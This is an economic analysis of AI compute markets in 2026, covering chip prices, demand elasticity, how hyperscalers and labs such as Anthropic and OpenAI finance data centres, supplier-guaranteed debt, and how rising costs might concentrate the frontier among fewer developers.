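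Purchases kept growing throughout. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October was 110 per cent higher than a year earlier, although higher prices account for some of the increase. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 329 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, a private-company research firm, this spending reached nearly $9.9 billion in the third quarter, over 75 per cent more than in the second.

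Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. The company returned to an operating loss, though about $2 billion of charges for matching donations also contributed. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges, fell from about 19 to 15 per cent, a drop Anthropic accepted to get the compute.

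Customers, meanwhile, paid less for each task even as compute rental prices rose. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, without reducing its margins. Some of the rise in rental prices may still have been passed on to customers, because Anthropic might have cut its prices further if compute had been cheaper. Labs also dealt with the shortage by limiting use.

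How much of a cost increase users pay also depends on how many developers face it. If all developers pay more for chips, they can all raise prices without losing customers to one another. A developer that alone has to pay a copyright settlement will find it harder to recover the money, because its customers can switch to a rival. A settlement for past copying also adds nothing to the cost of future chips or queries, so it falls mainly on shareholders. Evans expects competition to make model access a low-margin commodity as the shortage eases. Labs would then have little margin to absorb higher costs, so users would pay most of any increase that hit the whole industry.

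### Why these figures don't give an elasticity

These figures don't directly give the elasticity of demand for compute. The one-year price of an H100 rose by 60 per cent, while Anthropic's spending on compute grew to about 4.3 times its earlier level. Dividing 4.3 by 1.6 suggests that it bought about 2.7 times as much compute. Treating that increase as a response to the higher price would make the elasticity positive, and would wrongly imply that a tax on compute encourages developers to buy more of it.

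Chip prices rose in 2026 because people wanted far more AI, especially for writing software, and developers bid against each other for the chips to serve them. Petrol likewise gets more expensive in summer because more people want to drive. In both cases, it would be a mistake to treat the higher price as the cause of the higher demand. Memory prices rose because of the same demand for AI. Kress called tight memory supply "a symptom of the same demand surge that's driving our own growth."

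Anthropic could pay for expensive short-term compute in the third quarter partly because its revenue had grown by almost half since the second quarter. A tax or a lawsuit would raise a developer's costs without adding revenue, so the purchases of 2026 probably overstate how willing a developer would be to pay those costs.

To measure the elasticity, researchers need a change in cost that is unrelated to demand, such as a tax that one state introduces and its neighbour doesn't. They also need a market in which the quantity sold can change. As long as factories sell every chip they can make, total purchases stay the same whether or not buyers are sensitive to price.

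### What research in other industries suggests

Tax rules have provided changes of this kind for research in general. Many governments let companies set part of their research spending against tax, and change the rules at different times, often for reasons unrelated to how much research companies want to do. The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed studies of these changes in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of tax credit leads to about a dollar of extra research, which corresponds to an elasticity of around −1. A company with that elasticity spends the same amount of its own money on research whatever the research costs.

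In *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002), Nick Bloom, Rachel Griffith and Van Reenen studied data from nine rich countries for 1979 to 1997. They estimated that when the cost of research falls by 10 per cent, companies do just over 1 per cent more of it in the short run and just under 10 per cent more in the long run. The long-run response is larger because companies take time to hire researchers and start projects.

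Suppose demand for compute responded in the same way and suppliers passed on every cost increase. Doubling the price of electricity raises the yearly cost of a data centre by about 7 per cent, so developers would cut their compute purchases by less than 1 per cent at first and by about 6.5 per cent in the long run. With compute growing fivefold a year, the larger cut would delay them by about two weeks. Doubling the price of chips, servers and networks raises the yearly cost by 64 to 76 per cent. Purchases would then fall by 5 or 6 per cent at first and by around 40 per cent in the long run, and the long-run fall would delay developers by about four months.

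The short-run figure probably applies better to AI compute. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't quickly cut much of its compute when the price rises, just as a drug company can't quickly halve its laboratories.

The long-run figure is more doubtful. Some companies relabel ordinary spending as research to claim a credit, which makes research look more sensitive to its cost than it is. National figures also count research that companies moved in from abroad, which adds nothing to the world's total. Both effects would make the true elasticity closer to zero than −1. Competition at the frontier might do the same, because a developer that falls a few months behind can lose customers. However, the tax studies looked at the cost of research as a whole, whereas a developer facing more expensive compute can also buy less of it by shifting money to staff or better algorithms.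 A lab that has raised a fixed sum, can't raise more and spends that sum on compute has an elasticity of about −1, whatever its rivals do.

The studies also draw on fairly modest cost changes, mostly decreases, at ordinary companies, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the price of chips doubles. A long-run elasticity between −0.1 and −1 is a reasonable guess for frontier compute, but no one has measured it.

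### Who gives up compute first

These elasticities describe a whole market, of which frontier developers are only a part. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The world probably had about 16 million H100-equivalents running by then. OpenAI had around 1.7 million, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's stock, but perhaps half of that went to cloud customers and other work, such as choosing which videos and ads to show. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

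A price rise can reduce the total amount of AI compute while barely affecting the frontier, as long as frontier developers are willing to pay more than other buyers. Suppose a measure leaves the world with 10 per cent less AI compute than it would have had, and the leading developers would have held 40 per cent of the original total. They can keep all of their compute if everyone else gives up a sixth of theirs.

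Smaller buyers were already losing out in 2026. Hindustan Times reports that cloud companies began to ask for multi-year contracts with up to 30 per cent paid in advance as leading labs took up the available capacity. One start-up needed 120 chips for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract.

A lab with money can't always get more compute, though. Anthropic asked Meta for chips this year, and Meta decided to keep them for now. Epoch AI thinks larger recommender systems may earn Meta tens of billions of dollars a year, so a frontier lab would struggle to outbid Meta's advertising business. Long contracts tie up much of the remaining compute. Anthropic did agree to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, but that moved compute from one frontier developer to another.

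The share of compute that leading developers can gain by outbidding other buyers is also shrinking. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 80 per cent within five years. A 10 per cent cut in the total would then take half of everyone else's compute if the two leaders gave up none. Soon afterwards there would be hardly anyone left to outbid, and the leaders' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. A charge that barely reduces frontier developers' compute in 2026 could therefore fall largely on them by about 2030.

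## Can large technology companies absorb higher costs better than debt-financed labs?

In principle, hyperscalers can pay for more expensive compute out of their profits, while debt-financed labs need outside money. But in 2026 some hyperscalers began spending more cash than they brought in, and Anthropic raised more money than most governments could borrow in a year.

### What the hyperscalers have left

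In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent over $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets (capital spending), 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the whole year, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion.

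In Alphabet's unaudited third-quarter results, operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash and capital spending was $51.4 billion. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was therefore −$9.1 billion. It also sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. To meet its capital spending plan for the year, it would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December, at least $20 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter.

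Alphabet still made an operating profit of about $41 billion on revenue of $127.6 billion. Profit and cash flow differ because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years it is in use, while the company pays for it upfront. If Alphabet's capital purchases had cost 10 per cent more, it would have needed another $5.1 billion that quarter and its free cash flow would have dropped to about −$14 billion, but its profit would hardly have changed. A company with those profits can easily borrow $5 billion.

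Alphabet's shareholders may object to its spending before its lenders do. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that the shares fell about 11 per cent after the results and that analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, nevertheless said capital spending would rise considerably in 2027, according to Arab48's *"ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026).

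Microsoft is in a more comfortable position. It had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the same quarter, 27 per cent less than a year before, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from its largest ever share sale. That is about two thirds of its planned capital spending for the year. Amazon's operations generated $139.5 billion in cash in 2025 and would have to generate over 50 per cent more to cover its planned capital spending for 2026.

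In May, Epoch AI noted that capital spending was taking most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. By autumn, Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its operating profits. The hyperscalers can still pay more for compute than anyone else, but some now depend on investors to fund additional compute.

### What the labs earn and what they owe

Anthropic rents almost all of its compute, so it has little capital spending. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash and it spent $482 million on equipment and buildings, according to unaudited figures in Tully's article. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

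Anthropic listed its shares in November. It received about $91.6 billion from the public sale, and seven suppliers, including Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately (Anthropic, 2026). That makes about $250 billion before the banks' fees, including the $132 billion it held at the end of September.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, totalled $900.9 billion in a 10 November filing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

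Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it leaves their capacity unused. Other contracts are easier to leave. From March, it can end its agreement with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, with 90 days' notice. Infobae puts the part of its total commitments that depends on termination rights, or on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, at $213.8 billion. Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and five of them supply about a quarter of its revenue (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*).

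By a rough calculation, Anthropic could meet its existing commitments through 2030 even if its revenue had stopped growing in October 2026. By the end of that month its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that rate, the company would take in about $344 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030. It would owe $452 billion under its existing commitments and spend perhaps another $106 billion on everything else, if partner fees kept pace with revenue and other costs stayed at their level of early 2026. Its cash would cover the shortfall of about $214 billion, with some $36 billion left over.

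If the committed compute cost 10 per cent more, the extra $45 billion would use up the remainder. This calculation leaves out interest, tax, and the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031 but has not counted among its commitments. However, Anthropic could lower its costs by cancelling some contracts. It can therefore absorb a large rise in costs for several years if its revenue keeps growing, but a much smaller one if growth stops.

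OpenAI has less room to absorb higher costs. It told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to an anonymous source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. These figures are unaudited. Annualised revenue was a little over $25 billion in February, so total revenue for 2026 will probably be around $40 billion, while OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute alone. In 2025, its reported costs exceeded its revenue by $21 billion. A 10 per cent rise in the price of its compute would add $5 billion a year to the amount it has to raise.

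| Company | Revenue | Free cash flow | Spending plans or obligations | New outside capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion in Q3 2026 | −$9.1 billion in Q3 | $195–205 billion in 2026 | $41.1 billion in Q3 |
| Microsoft | $92.3 billion in Q3 2026 | $18.6 billion in Q3 | $170 billion in 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion in Q3 2026 | $3.5 billion in the first half | $900.9 billion up to 2045 | $117.6 billion in November |
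| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year in October (reported) | Not published | About $50 billion of compute in 2026 | Seeking a new round |

Some companies sit between the hyperscalers and the labs, borrowing to build data centres and renting them out. Oracle, a software company that now builds for OpenAI, generated $20.8 billion in cash from its operations in the year to May 2025 and put $21.2 billion into capital spending. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus reported capital spending of $8.7 billion for 2024 on revenue of $1.9 billion, 77 per cent of which came from two customers. Both companies have grown a great deal since, but builders in this business typically still borrow first and earn the money back over years of rent.

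### How Anthropic borrowed through its suppliers

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, almost none of it borrowed by Anthropic itself.

About $34.5 billion pays for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps to make. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several banks. They lend to a company set up for this deal. That company buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the chips. They release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so there is never much debt without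 equipment to secure it.

The debt comes in three layers, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repaid | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Broadcom profits from selling the systems and has a long record of steady cash flow, so lenders trust its promise more than Anthropic's alone.

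The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. That gap reflects more than the value of the guarantee, because the B lenders are also repaid last and would want extra interest for that even if Broadcom were not involved.

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $32 billion. The A lenders would get all of their $30 billion back without any money from Broadcom. The B lenders would share the remaining $2 billion and lose more than half of what they were owed. If the chips sold for only $20 billion, Broadcom would have to pay the A lenders the missing $10 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. Because the order of repayment matters in both cases and the guarantee only in the second, Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound on what the guarantee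 is worth.

Five project companies took out separate loans for the buildings, borrowing about $15.2 billion for sites with room for 1.43 gigawatts of IT equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the finished buildings, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 per cent. Google's support there begins only with the lease, once a building is delivered. Until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction, which may be why the rate is fairly high.

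Anthropic has since arranged a larger deal of the same kind. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for it, UA.News reports in *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Broadcom guaranteed 87 per cent of the debt in the first deal. In the new one, if the equipment's price is less than 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding, Broadcom makes up the difference between the two, so the lenders carry more of the risk.

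Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which is added to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, new notes carry 13 per cent. UA.News reports that Broadcom may then also convert them into shares at 15 per cent below the market price. Weak sales would therefore raise Anthropic's borrowing costs when it most needs to borrow.

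### What one percentage point costs

An extra percentage point of interest on $50 billion, the upper estimate for building a gigawatt of capacity, adds $500 million a year. That is close to the site's yearly electricity bill, so it costs the owner about as much as a doubling of the power price.

That comparison holds only while the owner owes the full $50 billion. If the owner repays the loan in equal instalments over five years, as a buyer of chips might, raising the rate from 6 to 7 per cent adds about $325 million a year, or 2.7 per cent of each payment. The effect is larger for buildings because owners pay them off over a longer time. On a 15-year loan, going from 7 to 8 per cent raises each payment by 6.4 per cent.

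A rise in interest rates also doesn't change the payments on existing fixed-rate loans, but it makes building new data centres and refinancing old ones more expensive. A developer that wants to grow fivefold a year still has most of its borrowing ahead of it, so it is more exposed than a company that has finished building.

Equity also becomes more expensive when investors value a company at less, because the company has to give up a larger stake to raise the same amount. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but the shares eventually sold at a price that implied about $1.5 trillion. At the earlier valuation, the same number of shares would have raised roughly $39 billion more, which is 26 times the $1.5 billion book settlement.

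### How a lawsuit could raise the price of capital

The Paypers dates the fall in Anthropic's valuation to a company briefing on its finances and a 6.4 per cent drop in the Nasdaq 100 index on 5 November. The courts had little to do with the fall, but it suggests what a legal threat could do to the valuation if investors took it seriously.

Lenders charge interest to cover the losses they expect. If they think a developer is two percentage points more likely to default each year, and they expect to lose half their money in a default, they need about one more point of interest to break even. A suit for damages alone is unlikely to raise the rate that much for a company with $250 billion in cash, but a court order to withdraw a leading model might. Anthropic depends on its newest models for most of its revenue, and it would owe its cloud suppliers the same rent while the model was off the market.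 It might also miss the revenue conditions in its agreement with Broadcom. If it then had to issue $10 billion of notes, the four extra points of interest would cost $400 million a year.

On these assumptions, a legal threat that raised the interest rate on $150 billion of new borrowing by one percentage point would cost the developer $1.5 billion a year, as much as the one-time book settlement. The developer would pay this even if it eventually won, because lenders charge for the risk while the case is open. A proposed law could also raise borrowing costs before any legislature had voted on it, particularly on loans for buildings that might never get a permit.

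There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, four months after a court approved the settlement and while the music publishers' suit was still open. Anthropic warned in its prospectus about the dangers of its own models, and investors still asked for more shares than it had planned to sell. Either they thought the legal risks were small or they had allowed for them in the price.

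### Could the money run out?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on frontier compute in the near term. Lenders committed nearly $50 billion to a plan Anthropic had announced when it was much smaller, and the company's revenue then grew fivefold in about five months. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the TPU deal as the first in a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts for several labs by 2028. Each loan a lab repays on time should make the next one easier to get.

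Anthropic's listing, which came after the study, is further evidence for this view. Technology shares had been falling for weeks, and the Nasdaq was down more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic still made the largest stock-market debut on record, and its shares closed 17 per cent higher on the first day.

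Anthropic's success is limited evidence about the whole industry, though, because it is one company and was growing faster than almost any other in history. Its loans also relied on a guarantee from its supplier Broadcom, which would be hard to extend indefinitely. Broadcom's two known guarantees already expose it to as much as $72 billion. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts of TPU systems would need up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, it could owe around $580 billion, less whatever the labs had repaid. If a big lab failed, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders just as it lost one of its largest customers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says in the UA.News report that such guarantees may protect each lender while concentrating the risk in the financial system.

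The value of the collateral is uncertain too. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them. Losses would be greatest in a general slump, when every lender would be trying to sell chips at once.

Some deals have also failed or changed price. CoreWeave hoped to sell its shares for $47 to $55 when it listed in March 2025, but sold them for $40. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. Oracle replied that its developer had picked a different investor and that the project was on schedule. By autumn 2026 several companies had postponed listing their shares, and borrowing costs had risen as investors began to doubt whether trillions of dollars of data centres would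 pay for themselves, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

None of these setbacks stopped the growth of compute. CoreWeave's shares rose well above $40 within months, and capital spending in 2026 broke records. But the sums are becoming large relative to the world economy. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. It calculates that once the leading labs have taken over most of the world's AI compute, they could keep quadrupling their own compute only if that spending more than doubled every year. Two doublings would take it to about $4 trillion a year. Investors may well finance this growth in 2027 but refuse to provide the much larger sums it would require in 2029.

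Executives at companies that rent out chips already complain about a shortage of capital. A sponsored article in The Information, based on a panel with Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calls capital the real bottleneck. All three companies would benefit from easier lending, and the panellists did not entirely support that claim. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said there would always be money to build for customers with good credit. Nebius borrowed against Meta's promise to buy any capacity Nebius could not sell. Both examples suggest that lenders have plenty of money for projects backed by a rich company and much less for others.

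### Who would be hit first

A sudden rise in costs or interest rates would affect the builders first. A small cloud company or data-centre developer needs a new loan for each site, has few customers and earns nothing from a site until it opens. Some of its tenants would look less creditworthy at the same time. WGCU reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor in Anthropic, said before the listing that the firm had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure. Oracle is larger and has other businesses, but its expansion depends heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay.

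OpenAI would probably come next, since it spends more than it earns and needs new investors to cover the gap. In a bad market it could still raise money at a lower valuation, or cut research compute to fit the money it had. Anthropic has enough cash to protect it for several years, but its fixed commitments would become dangerous if revenue stalled. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners quoted by Infobae, expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then return to losses.

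Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would be the last to run short of money. They could sell bonds, stop buying back shares or use more of their cloud capacity themselves. They also have the most freedom to stop building, because a company whose main business is advertising or software can postpone a data centre and remain profitable, and its shareholders might prefer that. A 10 per cent cut in the four companies' capital spending would remove about $73 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic has to pay under its commitments over the next twelve months. Much of the compute bought with that money would have gone to the labs, which rent from three of the four. If investors do become a limit on frontier AI, a decision by the richest companies to build less could therefore have a larger effect than the failure of a weak borrower.

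## Do higher costs leave fewer developers at the frontier, and does that change the pace?

A cost that a rich company can absorb may drive a poorer one out of the business or cause it to stop competing for the lead. The effect on the pace of progress then depends on how the remaining developers respond to having fewer rivals and how they use the chips and staff that the others give up.

### Why the frontier has room for few companies

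Much of what a frontier developer spends doesn't depend on how many customers it has. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute for research and internal work cost at least 36 cents for each dollar of revenue. A rival with a tenth of the sales would have to spend about $3.60 per dollar of revenue to match that spending.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded from such economies of scale that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can serve it more cheaply than several. Entrants also have to hire scarce researchers away from the leaders, and they can learn less from published work now that leading developers keep their methods secret. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where models are cheaper to build and more engineers know how to build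 them.

In a simple textbook model, companies share a market of a given size and each pays the same fixed cost. The number that can cover their costs is

*number of companies = √(market size ÷ fixed cost)*

A market with yearly sales of $100 billion and a fixed cost of $4 billion per company has room for five companies. Doubling the fixed cost reduces that number to three, while quadrupling sales instead raises it to ten.

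The market for AI has grown much faster than that, yet few companies lead it. The economist John Sutton offered an explanation for such markets in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs depend on technology, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory, but companies choose how much to spend on advertising or research. In a bigger market, better quality wins more customers, so each company spends more to keep up with the others, and the cost of competing grows with sales. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets tended to be less concentrated. Where companies advertised heavily, a few dominated even in the largest countries.

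In the basic version of his model, the number of companies *N* that a very large market can support satisfies

*N + 1/N − 2 = β/2*

where β is the percentage increase in research spending that buys one per cent more quality. If β is 3, *N* is about 3.2, so there is room for three companies. The formula contains neither the size of the market nor the price of compute. If everything used in research doubled in price, each company would spend the same as before and get half as much for it. Quality would be about a fifth lower, but three companies would remain. A flat fee that doesn't depend on how much research a company does has a different effect. If it took up 30 per cent of each company's spending, there would be room for only two.

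Nobody has measured β for AI, and the model assumes that all companies can raise money equally easily, although a hyperscaler and a debt-financed lab cannot. The model still gives a reason to doubt that more expensive compute must reduce the number of developers. Higher prices might slow them all without forcing any to leave the frontier.

### Flat costs and charges on compute

The accounts of Anthropic and MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese developer, show how differently the two kinds of cost affect large and small developers. The table uses yearly spending of $34 billion for Anthropic, based on its pace in early 2026, and $420 million for MiniMax, based on its pace in 2025. The $20 million for lawyers is an assumption.

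| Added cost | Share of Anthropic's yearly spending | Share of MiniMax's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 500 compliance staff, $165 million | 0.5% | 39% |
| Lawyers for a copyright suit, $20 million | 0.06% | 5% |
| Settlement the size of *Bartz*, $1.5 billion, once | 4% | 360% |
| Charge of 5% on compute | 2.6% | At least 1.7% |

The charge on compute burdens Anthropic about as much as MiniMax, and perhaps more. The figure for MiniMax covers only its research compute, which Denain and Wu put at $141 million over a year. The flat costs are trivial for Anthropic but could ruin MiniMax. Damages for copying depend on how many works a developer copied, so a small company that used the same pirated library would owe as much as a large one. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax over its video generator in September 2025.

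In practice a small developer would hire fewer than 500 compliance staff, and legislators can exempt it altogether. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but copyright law has no exemption for small developers.

### When a leader gains from a higher cost

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from an increase in its own costs if the market price rises by more. Suppose a large developer spends $6 to supply a service that smaller rivals supply for $10, and the market price is $10. A new rule adds 50 cents per unit to the large developer's costs and $2 to its rivals'. The rivals now have to charge $12 or leave the market. If the price rises to $12, the large developer's margin grows from $4 to $5.50 per unit. It will lose some customers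 because of the higher price, but it may also gain customers from rivals that leave.

Buying up a scarce input can have the same effect. Chip rental prices rose about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. The increase most affected companies that needed chips at short notice. The two labs needed the capacity for their own customers, and there is no evidence that they bought it to harm anyone.

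Lobbying is harder to interpret because a developer may sincerely think a rule is necessary and also gain from it. Vipra and Korinek warn that leading developers may seek rules that keep competitors out, and OpenAI was already asking for more regulation in 2023.

*Speed-to-Power* (Perault, 2025) makes this argument about electricity as well. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that owns stakes in many AI start-ups. He says hyperscalers can lock in long-term power contracts at good rates while start-ups face volatile prices and long waits, so scarce energy could protect the incumbents. He adds that rules on reporting energy and water use would burden small teams most. He wants large power users to pay for the grid upgrades they cause, which would be fair to other customers but would also raise the costs of the start-ups' largest competitors. He gives no figures for start-ups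 that failed to get power. Most start-ups rent compute from a cloud company and never sign a power contract, so scarce energy would affect them mainly through the price of the chips they rent.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a measured case of a rule that favoured large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied it in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They recorded which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used, for instance to place ads or count visitors, before and after enforcement began in May 2018. A week after that date, the websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the large suppliers, so concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. (The researchers measured concentration by squaring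 each supplier's market share and adding up the results, which gives large suppliers extra weight.)

By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. The study supports the idea that a legal burden can favour large companies even if it targets the data practices they are best known for. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because a website can drop a supplier in minutes and restore it a few months later, whereas a lab that has lost its researchers and chips can't easily return.

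### From competitor to landlord

Some developers have already given up a leading position or rented out computing capacity they needed to compete for one. Vipra and Korinek listed Inflection AI among the leading labs in 2023, but Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Elon Musk's xAI merged into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Three months later, the combined company agreed to rent xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, to Anthropic.

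Colossus 1 has over 220,000 chips and draws 300 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. Anthropic's lease, which also included part of the newer Colossus 2, covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic and SpaceX then enlarged the lease several times. IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that by October the contracts were worth up to $120.5 billion and that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. Google agreed to pay another $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips.

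The original rent works out at roughly $5.30 per chip-hour. At that rate, SpaceX gives up $4.6 billion a year in rent for each 100,000 chips it keeps for Grok. A high price for compute therefore puts pressure even on a developer that owns its chips. If its own models earn less than a competitor would pay for the same chips, it makes more money by renting them out. Musk seems to have reasoned this way. According to *New York Times* reporting relayed in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, in August he briefly renamed an internal group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", and he told engineers that revenue per chip mattered more than benchmark scores.

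Cost was only one reason SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and perhaps not the main one. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres. IBTimes UK reports that the Memphis site used less than half of its capacity in 2025. SpaceX was also about to sell shares, and its AI division had lost $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. In *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, Alderson (2026) thinks that preparation for the share sale, a real shortage of compute and SpaceX's skill at building data centres quickly all played a part.

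SpaceX hasn't stopped competing at the frontier either. Its AI division invested $16.44 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the division's revenue of $7.56 billion, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. It can also take back the chips it rents to Anthropic, because either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). But in November the company disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator, and the president of the AI division told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic.

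### How followers keep up

Higher costs at the frontier are less of a barrier to developers that are content to follow. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns what works could skip most of the experiments and repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. It can read papers, pick up rumours, study how a finished model behaves or train on the model's outputs. In the year it reported, MiniMax spent about 3 per cent as much on research compute as OpenAI had in 2024. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for training.

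If followers can skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 per cent, although that figure is a lower bound because it still includes the cost of researching them. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if it were conclusive, it would be little help in judging how close a follower can get to the frontier.

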